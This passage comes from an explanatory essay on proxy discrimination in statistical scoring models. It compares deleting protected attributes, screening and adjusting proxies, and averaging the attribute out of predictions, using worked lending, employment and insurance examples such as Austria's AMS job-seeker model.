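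Removing sex produced the largest reductions, about 80%, in logistic regression on income and in boosted trees on employment. In the income data, logistic regression gave women a weight of −0.86. Without this weight, women whose predicted chance of being high earners was between about 30% and 50% would have passed the cutoff. They made up 6.9% of the sample, or about 14% of the women, so setting the weight to zero would have raised the share of women predicted to be high earners by about 14 percentage points.

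Removing race reduced the gap by only about 20% on both census datasets. Proxies may be one reason, since features in the income data such as place of birth carry some information about race.

These tests used a 50% cutoff, but many lenders would refuse an applicant at a much lower risk of default. Höltgen and Oliver also did not compare deleting the attribute with methods designed to shrink the gap. Their results support deleting the attribute over leaving it in an otherwise ordinary model, but they do not show that deletion is the best remedy.

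### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a model with gender as an input to decide who should get job training. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, advisers would have had to use it from 1 January 2021. The model predicted each job seeker's chance of finding work. As Allhutter et al. (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe, it sorted people into three groups:

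- Group A had at least a 66% chance of working 90 days in the next seven months.
- Group C had a chance of 25% or less of working 180 days in the next two years.
- Group B was everyone else.

The service planned to spend the most on group B because it assumed group A would manage without help and group C would gain little from it. Advisers could overrule the model.

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published a logistic regression for the seven-month prediction. Its baseline was a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, good health, a steady work history and a favourable local job market, who had a 52% chance. Being a woman subtracted 0.14 from the log-odds, which lowered the chance to 49%. Caring duties, which the model counted only for women, subtracted another 0.15 and lowered it to 45%. Höltgen and Oliver report that the Austrian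 system put 5% of women and 3% of men in group C.

The service's defenders said these penalties represented the "harsh reality" of the job market. Allhutter et al. reply that a low score could help cause the outcome it predicts, because people in group C would lose access to training, find less work as a result, and then appear in the data used to update the model.

Höltgen and Oliver didn't have the Austrian data, so they rebuilt the group C prediction with the Swiss records and ran it with and without gender. The final column gives the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who found enough work above one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

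| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Gap in points | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, dropping gender would have kept about 22 more women in every thousand eligible for training and made 6 more men in every thousand ineligible. The ranking score hardly changed. With logistic regression, the effect on eligibility was much smaller and no larger than the variation between random splits of the data, so most of the evidence comes from the trees, which the Austrian service did not use.

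A separate test of the Austrian model found that it widened a gap in the other direction. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, applied the version for young adults to 678 job seekers in Vienna, keeping about 200 of them for testing. In the test data, women were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work within the seven months. But the gap between the shares of women and men that the model put in the high-chance group was 19 points, and with a logistic regression trained on the Viennese data it was 30 points. This counted against women, because people in the high-chance group were to get less help. Among people who went on to find no work, women were 19 points more likely than men to be in that group by mistake. The study did not test dropping gender alone, so it can't show how much of the gap came from that input. The harm might also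 have been limited, because the service had said that people under 25 would get full support whichever group they were in.

Dropping gender would not fix one weakness in the plan to withhold training from group C. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low predicted chances than for people with medium ones.

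Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before the national launch. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a court ruled for the employment service five years later because advisers still made the final decisions. The case concerned data protection, so the court did not decide whether using gender was discriminatory. The service had already deleted its data and will not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

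### When deletion helps

The main objection to leaving protected attributes out, or "blindness", is that other features still encode them. Hinsch argues that any dataset rich enough to be useful will contain countless proxies, so a model can in effect still identify the people the deletion was meant to protect. Höltgen and Oliver accept that blindness doesn't guarantee fairness, but present it as one useful modelling choice. They recommend testing models both with and without the attributes where possible, and warn against dropping attributes by default, particularly in medicine, where using them may do more good than harm.

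The argument for deleting a protected attribute is strongest when the attribute would have counted against the disadvantaged group. By the R-squared rule for linear models, the remaining features recover only part of the group effect unless they predict membership perfectly, so deletion removes part of the penalty. But if the attribute would have helped the group, deletion removes part of the benefit. Hinsch gives the example of car insurance, where women cause fewer accidents on average but pay the same as men once insurers can't consider sex. He adds that including sex could also improve women's credit scores if they are better credit risks, though the evidence for that is inconclusive.

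Whether an attribute helps or hurts a group also depends on how the decision-maker uses the score. The Austrian model's penalty for women could move them into group C, where they could lose access to training. If the service had given training to the people with the lowest scores, the same penalty would have helped women get it.

Deleting a protected attribute also achieves more when the remaining features predict it poorly. Postcode is a poor predictor of sex, for example, so a lender whose only proxy was postcode would remove nearly all of a direct penalty on women by deleting sex. A lender with hundreds of features can't assume this and would have to check by trying to predict sex from the features it kept. That requires records of applicants' sex, which most American lenders outside the mortgage market don't have.

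## The case for removing or adjusting the proxies as well

Suppose a lender deletes sex from its records but keeps each applicant's title, Mr or Ms. Few people who object to using sex would accept this, because the model can give the titles the weight it would have given to sex. Supporters of removing proxies apply the same reasoning to less obvious proxies. If a lender may not lower a woman's score because of her race, they argue, it shouldn't lower her score for living in a district that predicts default only because of its residents' race.

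American credit law partly supports this view. In 2020 Upstart, an online lender that uses educational data, agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. According to the firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a lender that uses a close proxy for a protected attribute commits disparate treatment, just as if it had used the attribute itself. The firm's final report, published under the same title (2024), describes a close proxy as a variable that predicts the outcome solely or largely because it correlates with the attribute. The 2026 change to Regulation B kept a narrower version of this rule. National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* reports that lenders are still liable for neutral criteria that work as proxies, if someone designed or applied them with intent to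 favour or disadvantage a group.

Most features are harder to judge than a title, because they carry information about both repayment and the group. *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2021) gives the example of housing in the German credit data, which correlates with both credit risk and sex. It argues that it is very difficult, and sometimes almost impossible, to separate such a feature's influence on the target from its correlation with the protected attribute. A lender therefore needs a rule for which features to drop, and perhaps a way to adjust some of the others.

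### How lenders review their variables

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders screen model features for proxies. The review usually has two stages. Staff first read through the list of features, remove protected attributes and obvious proxies, and consider whether each remaining feature has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then test whether any remaining feature correlates highly with a protected attribute. A former regulator said that lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists. Green features have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones cannot be used in a model.

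The second stage is a proxy screen, a rule that drops features whose association with a protected attribute exceeds a threshold. No regulator has published a threshold, and Relman Colfax notes that the federal agencies have not prescribed precise methods for testing credit models. A lawyer whom Black and colleagues interviewed complained of having no "concrete, crispy, guidance", though the complaint was about tests for disparate impact, not proxies. Each lender therefore picks its own cutoff. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* mentions "empirically derived thresholds" without giving the numbers. Researchers haven't agreed on a cutoff either. In their test for sensitive features, Pelegrina and colleagues set the threshold at the median score, which marks about half of the features in any dataset as suspect.

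A Federal Reserve report to Congress on credit scoring used a narrower screen. It examined how strongly each credit characteristic correlated with loan performance and with demographics, and treated those that correlated strongly with both as possible sources of unequal effects. This screen would not flag a characteristic that reveals race but doesn't predict default.

Suppose a lender sets its cutoff at a correlation of 0.3 with group membership. This cutoff would remove the postcode in the two-district city, but it fails when there are many weak proxies or when a strong proxy applies to very few people.

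### A hundred weak proxies

Suppose half of all applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and the lender has 100 yes-or-no features. For each feature, 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes. Within each group, the answers are independent of one another. Each feature then has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership, so all 100 pass.

To guess someone's group from all the features, the lender only has to count the yes answers. Group A averages 60 and group B averages 40, so each group's average is 10 away from the overall average of 50. This gives a variance between the groups of 10² = 100. The variance within each group is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The share of the total variance that lies between the groups is 100 ÷ 124, or about 0.81, which is also the R-squared for predicting membership from the features. In general, k such features with a correlation of r have an R-squared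 of

kr² ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r²)

| Features | R-squared | Share of applicants whose group the lender guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 98% |

Ten features gave an R-squared of 0.4 in the earlier example because they were uncorrelated with one another. Here the features are slightly correlated, since they all correlate with membership.

If the features predict default only through membership, about 81% of the group effect reappears in the average scores. A stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem for a lender with enough data. At a cutoff of 0.1, 300 features that each have a correlation of 0.09 with membership would all pass, and together they would predict membership with an R-squared of 0.71.

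Many lenders look for fairer models through drop-one analysis, in which they remove one feature at a time and retrain. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed named it as their main way of reducing gaps between groups, but one engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. Dropping one of the 100 features would lower the R-squared from 0.806 to 0.805.

The lender could instead test the features together. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by how well a model trained on all the other features predicts the protected attribute. This would expose the hundred weak proxies, but it wouldn't show which to drop, since they are all equally informative. If the lender applied its original limit of 0.3 to the correlation between membership and the best combination of features, it could keep only two of the 100.

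Features can also reveal a group in combination when none of them correlates with it individually. Suppose half of each group rents and half works nights. In group A the renters are the night workers, while in group B they are the day workers. Knowing only whether a person rents, or only whether they work nights, doesn't help predict their group, but knowing both identifies it with certainty. A machine-learning model can form such combinations internally. Relman Colfax found that none of Upstart's inputs meaningfully predicted race or national origin on its own, but the firm could not rule out proxies because its method couldn't check combinations.

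Upstart describes a different screen that would catch some weak proxies. It measures how well a feature predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, then again within a single demographic group. A feature fails if it loses most of its predictive power within the group. In Upstart's example, people called James or Mary might default more often than people called Michael or Jessica, but only because they tend to be older, so the link disappears among people of the same age. If the hundred features predicted default only through group membership, all of them would fail this screen, however low their correlations.

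A feature with an effect of its own, such as education in Žliobaitė's example, would usually pass. Relman Colfax found such features in Upstart's model. Some inputs predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or over, but Relman Colfax did not find that they predicted repayment solely or largely for that reason. It therefore did not class them as proxies for age, although a correlation cutoff might have removed them.

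### A flag that identifies a few people

The second failure involves a single feature. Suppose 1,000 of a lender's 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. Fifty of them have received a scholarship open only to that minority, and the lender's data include a flag for it.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

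If 50 of a minority's 1,000 members have a scholarship flag and none of the 9,000 other people do, then anyone with the flag belongs to the minority. But the flag's correlation with membership is only (50 × 9,000 − 950 × 0) ÷ √(1,000 × 9,000 × 50 × 9,950), or about 0.21, because the other 950 members don't have it. A rule that removes variables with correlations above 0.3 would keep the flag unless about 100 or more of the 1,000 members had the scholarship.

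The hundred weak proxies bring back most of the average gap between groups, whereas this flag has an R-squared of only 0.045 and brings back very little. But if the model gives the flag a negative weight, it lowers the scores of only the 50 people who have it, all of them in the minority, which is close to using membership directly.

### Testing a feature's most revealing values

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for cases like the scholarship flag. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths of an income scale or individual countries of birth. It then finds the region where the largest share of people belong to the protected group. If that share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy.

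Setting T at 95% for every group would protect small groups less than large ones, because membership in a small group is rarer to begin with. If a group makes up a share π of applicants, the odds that a random applicant belongs to it are π ÷ (1 − π). Learning that the applicant falls in a particular region multiplies these odds by the Bayes factor B, which is how many times more common the region is among members than among everyone else. For a group that makes up half of applicants, the odds start at 1, so reaching 95% takes a B of 19. For a group that makes up 3%, it takes a B of about 614.

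Sharma instead fixes B and works out the threshold for each group. The odds in the region are Bπ ÷ (1 − π), and converting odds to a share gives

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of applicants | B needed under a fixed 95% rule | Threshold T if B is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 10% | 171 | 68% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% |

The scholarship flag now fails because 100% of the people who have it belong to the minority, which is above the 68% threshold for a 10% group. For very small groups, a feature can fail even if most people in the region are not members.

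Sharma ran the test on the Adult income data with B set at 19. The test picked out several values that a correlation cutoff of 0.3 would have missed. Of the people born in Jamaica, 92.5% were Black, but the correlation between the two was only 0.13. Of the domestic staff in private houses, 94% were women, but the correlation was only 0.09. Mutual information, which some legal scholars have proposed for finding proxies, also gave misleading results. By that measure, being born in the United States revealed more about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China did, because far more people in the data were born in the United States.

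But the test can also pass features that a correlation cutoff would exclude. In the same data, living with a spouse in a civil marriage had a correlation of 0.43 with being a man, and 89% of the people in that category were men. Because two thirds of the people in the dataset were men, B was only 3.8, and the feature passed. The hundred weak proxies would pass too. For each one, 60% of the people who answer yes belong to group A, which gives a B of 1.5.

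The lender still has to choose B, and no regulator has set it. Sharma suggests using the Bayes factors of features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. The lender must also decide how small a region can be. If each region held only one person, some region would always consist entirely of group members, and every feature would fail.

Most lenders also have to run the test on estimates of race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and address. Errors in the estimates pull each region's share towards the group's share of all applicants. If the method gives every member a 90% probability of membership and every non-member 10%, a region that is 95% members appears to be 86%, and the feature passes when it should fail. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold. The correction doesn't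 work for postcodes, because the estimate of race depends on the address.

### Adjusting a feature instead of dropping it

A lender that finds a proxy can drop it or try to adjust it so that it reveals less about group membership. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the group's average from each member's value, which removes the feature's linear correlation with membership. Suppose group A averages one missed payment and group B averages half of one. Both groups then average zero after the subtraction, and the adjusted feature shows only how many more or fewer payments someone missed than their group's average.

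For a linear model, adjusting every feature this way solves the problem of the hundred weak proxies. If no feature is correlated with membership, no weighted sum of the features is either, so the R-squared falls from 0.81 to zero and the two groups have equal average scores.

Subtracting each group's average leaves other information about the group in place. In the two-district city, if the east is coded as 1 and the west as 0, group A averages 0.8 and group B averages 0.2. After the subtraction, group A's values are 0.2 or −0.8, and group B's are 0.8 or −0.2. The correlation is now zero, but each value identifies the person's group, which a decision tree can use even though a linear model can't. The subtraction also leaves group members concentrated in particular regions. In one of Sharma's artificial features, a single region was 91% members of a group that made up 20% of the data, yet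 the correlation was 0.02. The group averages hardly differed, so subtracting them would change almost nothing.

Subtracting group averages also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which Regulation B mostly rules out. And it treats people with the same record differently. If two applicants had each missed one payment, the one from group A would get a value of 0, while the one from group B would get 0.5 and a worse score.

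Upstart has made this type of adjustment to schools rather than applicants. According to Relman Colfax, its model groups colleges by their graduates' median income. Upstart separated the schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority from all other schools, and rescaled the incomes so that the two sets have the same average. Suppose graduates of the minority schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of the other schools earn $50,000. A minority school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its set, so the model treats it like a non-minority school whose graduates earn $55,000. The model can still distinguish between schools within each set, and Upstart doesn't need to know the applicant's race.

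Sharma's adjuster also does not use the applicant's group when making a decision. It adds a correction to the proxy, calculated from the applicant's other features. During training, the lender uses records of group membership to find corrections that lower the share of group members in the range of proxy values that most reveals membership. A penalty on large corrections keeps the adjusted proxy close to the original. Sharma compares the adjustment to capping the length of a credit history, so that very long histories no longer reveal who is old.

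Sharma first tried the adjuster on artificial data and measured how much the proxy improved a model's ranking score. When the proxy was a good predictor, including the original version raised the score by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with dropping it. The adjusted versions kept 68% to 88% of this gain when the adjuster was a small neural network, and 79% to 90% when it was a set of boosted trees. All the adjusted versions passed the proxy test. Adding random noise to the proxy also made it less revealing, but removed more of its predictive value.

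The second trial used 2018 census records from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The proxy was education, because people in the census category "some other race" made up 29% of those without a high-school diploma but 12% of everyone. Dropping education lowered the ranking score from 0.896 to 0.887. With the neural network, the adjusted feature kept 51% to 89% of that difference at the three weaker penalty settings, and it kept less as it became less revealing. Education counted as a proxy only because Sharma set B at 3. At the value of 19 used in the other tests, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would have fallen well below it.

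As Sharma acknowledges, the adjuster does not deal with proxies that many features form together, and it even depends on them. To move members of a group out of a revealing region, the correction must use information that distinguishes them from other people. Sharma therefore included two features in the artificial data that passed the test individually but jointly carried information about the group. The final model receives these features along with the adjusted one. Since the correction is a fixed function of features the model already has, a flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original proxy. Sharma's results don't rule this out, because the test is applied to one feature at a time. Sharma leaves joint proxies to tests for disparate impact, and adds that the law is unsettled on whether lenders may use group membership in training this way.

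### Selecting features by cause or by information

Another approach tries to work out how each feature comes to be related to the protected attribute. In *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, Galhotra and three co-authors start from a list of "admissible" features, through which the attribute may legitimately influence decisions. The lender has to draw up this list itself. Suppose it decides that income is admissible. It then puts every other feature through two checks:

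1. Does the feature still carry information about race among people with the same income? If not, the lender keeps it. Home ownership would pass if people with equal incomes were equally likely to own a home whatever their race.
2. If the feature fails the first check, does it still help to predict default once the lender knows income and the features it has already kept? If not, the lender can keep it, because an ideal model would ignore it.

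The lender drops any feature that fails both checks. A postcode would probably fail, because it can indicate race even among people with the same income and can also help predict default.

Running a separate statistical check on each of hundreds of features will produce some false results. Checking features in batches, and splitting a batch only if it fails, reduces the number of checks. On the German credit data, this took 81 checks instead of 525. On artificial data with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, individual checks wrongly discarded about 47 harmless features, while batch checks wrongly discarded fewer than five.

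In tests on medical spending, German credit, reoffending and income data, using every feature gave the most accurate models and the largest gaps in error rates between groups. The proposed method kept the gaps small without losing much accuracy. It also did better than a joint proxy screen, which trained a model to predict the protected attribute and dropped the features that model relied on most. The screen found some of the features carrying information about the attribute but missed others.

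A gap remained in the reoffending data because the method does not remove differences that come through admissible features. Those features were age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge, and they were correlated with race. The second check keeps features that carry information about the protected attribute on the grounds that an ideal model would not use them, but the fitted models did use some of them. The method also assumes that no influences in the data exactly cancel out, because if they did, a feature could look unrelated to race when it isn't. It can also discard safe features if only an experiment, not existing records, could show that they are safe.

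*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) gives each feature one score for usefulness and another for discrimination, without needing a list of admissible features. The usefulness score measures how much information about the outcome would be lost without the feature. The discrimination score multiplies three quantities: the information about the outcome that the feature shares with race, the dependence between the feature and race, and the same dependence among people with the same outcome. If any of these is zero, so is the score. Because features overlap, the method calculates how much each one adds to every possible subset of the others and takes a weighted average, called a Shapley value.

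They applied this to 5,334 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where the outcome was arrest within two years of release.

| Feature | Usefulness (× 100) | Discrimination (× 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 |
| Length of stay in custody | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Severity of charge | 0.17 | 1.39 |

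Age and prior offences were the strongest proxies for race, and prior offences were also by far the most useful predictor. To choose between features, the authors multiply each feature's discrimination score by a weight, which the analyst picks, and subtract the result from its usefulness score. If she gradually raises the weight and drops each feature whose final score falls below zero, the first to go is the severity of the charge, which is the weakest proxy of the five but also the least useful. Prior offences would be fourth. Galhotra and his co-authors had classed prior convictions as admissible, so their method would keep them however strongly they correlate with race.

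### What removal costs

The main objection to removing proxies is that models become less accurate, and lenders seem to tolerate little loss of accuracy. Black and colleagues heard of modellers who rejected fairer alternatives over tiny differences in performance, and of several companies that accepted no loss. Others allowed 1% or 2%. One vendor pointed out that some lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, and wondered why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination.

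The strength of the objection depends on why the feature predicts default. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose model predicts higher default rates for divorced people. The model uses two proxies for marital status that lose their predictive power once a statistician adds marital status itself. If the bank drops them, it loses accuracy only because it can no longer distinguish divorced applicants from others, which the law already forbids it to do directly. The same is true of the postcode in the two-district city. A lender that accepts the ban on using race has little reason to object to losing a feature that predicts default only through race.

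The loss is more serious for a feature with an effect of its own. Dropping education in Žliobaitė's example removes the 28 a year that came from the immigrant penalty, but also the 100 a year that education itself adds. Removing proxies can also hurt minorities. For example, if few applicants other than recent immigrants have rent records, a proxy screen could drop those records even though they help a lender recognise reliable payers among the immigrants.

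Removing proxies from conventional credit data may reduce predictive accuracy only slightly, because the data may have little proxy effect to remove. A Federal Reserve study rebuilt a credit score, including the choice of features, in settings designed to be neutral by race and by gender. The new scores were very close to the originals. This suggests that the credit characteristics in that model were not mainly proxies for race or gender, but the result may not hold for newer data such as education.

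Supporters of adjustment reply that a lender can keep the useful part of a feature. Sharma's results show that adjusted features can retain much of their predictive value, but a ranking score combines accuracy from the feature's own effect with accuracy from group membership. If people in one group earned less or defaulted more in the past, a model that still identifies them will score well. To keep the 100 in the education example and remove only the 28, an analyst has to estimate the immigrant penalty separately, which requires data on who is an immigrant.

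## The case for using the protected attribute to cancel its proxies

An analyst needs data on the group to separate a feature's own effect from a group effect, so some economists and actuaries would include the protected attribute when training the model, as Žliobaitė proposes. The model can then estimate the attribute's effect directly instead of attributing it to the other features, and the analyst removes that effect before the model scores anyone.

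### Fitting with the attribute, predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose using the protected attribute to cancel the proxy effect of variables they call contentious, such as zip codes and credit scores, which help predict the outcome but also correlate with race, sex or age. The analyst first fits the model with the protected attribute as an input, then makes predictions with the attribute set to its population average for everyone.

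In the notation of the omitted-variable formula, the fitted model is y = b₀ + b₁x + βs, and the prediction for someone with feature x is

b₀ + b₁x + βs̄

where s̄ is the share of people in group A. The last term is the same for everyone, so it affects the average score but not the differences between people. The feature keeps its own weight, b₁.

In the two-district city, the fitted model predicts an 8% risk of default, plus 24 percentage points for members of group A and nothing for living in the east. Half of the borrowers belong to group A, so replacing each borrower's group membership with the average of 0.5 gives everyone a predicted risk of 8 + 24 × 0.5 = 20%. The blind model gave 27.2% in the east and 12.8% in the west.

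The method is more useful when a proxy also has an effect of its own. Suppose living in the east itself added 5 points to the risk, whatever the borrower's group. A blind model would add 5 + 24 × 0.6 = 19.4 points for an eastern address. Pope and Sydnor's method would add only the 5 points, while a lender that dropped the postcode would add nothing and lose a genuine predictor.

The lender needs to know which group each past borrower belonged to, but not which group the applicant belongs to. If it subtracted group averages from its features instead, it would also need to know the applicant's group.

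Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, an American programme in which states predict which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits and refer them to job-search help. The states' models typically use education, previous job and local labour market conditions, but civil rights law bars the use of age, race and sex. Pope and Sydnor concluded that their method can eliminate proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than banning contentious variables, because they compared it with a model that excludes the proxies. A blind model that keeps the proxies will usually predict better than either, because they still carry information about group membership.

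### Averaging over the whole population

Setting an attribute to its average gives the average prediction in a linear model, but usually not in a logistic regression. Suppose someone would have a 10% risk as a member of one group and a 50% risk as a member of the other, and the groups are equal in size. The average of the two predictions is 30%. Setting membership to one half in the model instead gives 25%, because this averages the z values rather than the probabilities.

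In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) average the predictions, which works for any type of model. They describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs, but they add a formal justification and a way to keep total premiums at the right level.

Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims cost of a customer with features x who belongs to group d. A blind model charges

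μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(d | x) is the share of customers with features x who belong to group d. The insurer may never have recorded anyone's group, but its price still depends on which group each customer probably belongs to. Lindholm and colleagues replace this share with the group's share of all customers:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers in two postcodes. In both, members of group A cost 100 a year on average and members of group B cost 200. Group A makes up 80% of the first postcode and 20% of the second. Under a blind model, the price is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 in the first postcode and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180 in the second. The averaged price weights the groups by their overall shares, which are equal, so it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 in both postcodes.

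Where a feature affects costs directly, the averaged price still varies with it. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health insurance example in which most smokers are women:

| | Women | Men | Blind price | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims from 133 people | 4 claims from 24 people | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28 claims from 131 people | 48 claims from 301 people | 0.176 | 0.184 |

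The prices are expected claims per person. Under the blind model, smokers pay 0.053 more than non-smokers, mostly because 85% of smokers are women, who claim more than men whether or not they smoke. Averaging over sex reduces the difference to 0.016.

Women account for 44.8% of these customers and 53.6% of the claims. They pay 47.8% of the total under the blind price and 45.7% under the averaged price. The second figure is slightly above their share of the customers because a higher proportion of women than men smoke.

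The averaged prices also bring in only enough money for 110.77 claims instead of 112. In this example, sex makes more difference to claims among smokers, and most smokers are women, so using the overall shares of women and men to set every customer's price understates total claims. To make up the shortfall, the insurer can add a flat amount to each price, raise all prices by the same percentage, or change the weights. If it counts women as 48.3% of customers instead of 44.8%, the prices cover all 112 claims.

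An insurer is otherwise fairly free to choose the weights. If it gave group A a weight of 70% in the postcode example, it would charge everyone 130, but any price between 100 and 200 would be equally free of proxy effects. Lindholm and colleagues favour the population shares partly because they give the price a causal interpretation. Suppose sex influences both smoking and health, smoking influences health, and no unmeasured factor influences both smoking and health. The averaged price for smokers is then the expected cost if a randomly chosen customer were made to smoke. The formula still works without these assumptions, but the price loses that meaning.

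The method doesn't favour whichever group was treated worse in the past. If most smokers were men, who claim less in this example, a blind model would understate the cost of smoking, and averaging would raise smokers' premiums. The method also doesn't guarantee equal results. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), the same four actuaries describe a case where the protected attribute has no effect on claims once the other features are known. The obvious price uses only a feature whose correlation with the attribute is 0.1. Few people would call this proxy discrimination, but the price fails three standard tests of equality between groups. One test requires prices to be unrelated to the attribute, so the insurer would have to charge everyone the same to pass it. A competitor whose customers happened to show no such correlation could still use the feature.

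### Using the attribute in the decision itself

Some people would go further and give the model each person's group when it makes a decision, usually so that its predictions are calibrated within each group. In the postcode example, this means charging members of A 100 and members of B 200, wherever they live.

| | A, first postcode | B, first postcode | A, second postcode | B, second postcode | Average gap between groups |
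|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 120 | 120 | 180 | 180 | 36 |
| Attribute averaged out | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Attribute used in the price | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Both proposals start from the same fitted model and stop the postcode from acting as a proxy for the group. But averaging removes the group's effect, while using the attribute in the price applies all of it. The blind model produces 36% of the full gap, as the R-squared rule predicts for a correlation of 0.6.

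"Aware" can therefore describe two models that give the same person different scores. The Austrian employment service used gender in the decision itself, so a woman got a lower score than a man with the same record. Averaging over gender would have given both the same score.

Lindholm and colleagues use the term "best-estimate price" for the price that uses the attribute, because no other price based on the same information has a smaller average squared error. They would let an insurer use this price to calculate how much money it needs in total, and then divide that total among customers using averaged prices.

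Which proposal is better depends on whether the decision ought to reflect the difference between groups. If women cause fewer car accidents, as in Hinsch's example, a calibrated premium is lower for them, and averaging removes that advantage. In medicine, a doctor may need the best available estimate of a patient's risk, and an average over both sexes could mislead her about both men and women. A lender cannot tell from calibration why one group defaults more often, but has less reason to use the attribute if the gap came from worse loan terms or faulty records, because a calibrated score would then penalize the group for its past treatment.

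### Lower accuracy and competition

Averaging out the attribute makes predictions less accurate. In the postcode example, the blind price is 20 away from the expected cost for four in five customers and 80 away for the rest, a root-mean-square error of 40. The averaged price is 50 away for everyone. As with dropping a pure proxy, though, the only accuracy lost here had come from using postcodes to guess customers' groups.

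In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used New York City bail decisions and removed differences in the inputs between defendants of different races who would have behaved the same way if released. Their algorithms eliminated discrimination by this measure and also predicted more accurately. However, they used a different method from averaging and had to handle missing outcomes for defendants whom judges had detained, so the result doesn't show that averaging out race wouldn't reduce accuracy.

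A loss of accuracy can matter more when insurers compete. Suppose one insurer charges 150 in both postcodes and a competitor charges the blind prices of 120 and 180. Customers in the first postcode have a reason to choose the competitor, and those in the second have a reason to choose the insurer charging 150. If they switch, that insurer is left with customers who cost 180 and pay 150, a problem actuaries call adverse selection. A rule binding every insurer would remove this threat, though customers who found cover too expensive could still go without it.

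The final price may also differ from the expected cost. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, cite research showing that a fair cost model doesn't necessarily lead to fair prices, because insurers also adjust prices to what customers will pay. An insurer can start from an expected cost of 150 in both postcodes and still charge people in the second more if they shop around less. A regulator would therefore have to check the premiums as well as the cost model.

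### When the fitted model is wrong

The protected attribute can cancel its proxies only if the model describes the attribute's effect correctly. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of young women, young men, older women and older men. Young women cost it 200 a year each because of childbirth, and everyone else costs 100. Smoking has no effect on costs, but 80% of the young women smoke, compared with 20% of each other group.

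A linear model with only age and smoking adds a surcharge of about 37 for smokers. If the insurer includes sex, the surcharge falls to about 21. The rest remains because a single weight for sex can't express an effect that applies only to the young, so smoking still helps the model identify young women. Setting sex to its average doesn't change this remaining surcharge. It falls to zero only if the insurer lets the effect of sex vary with age.

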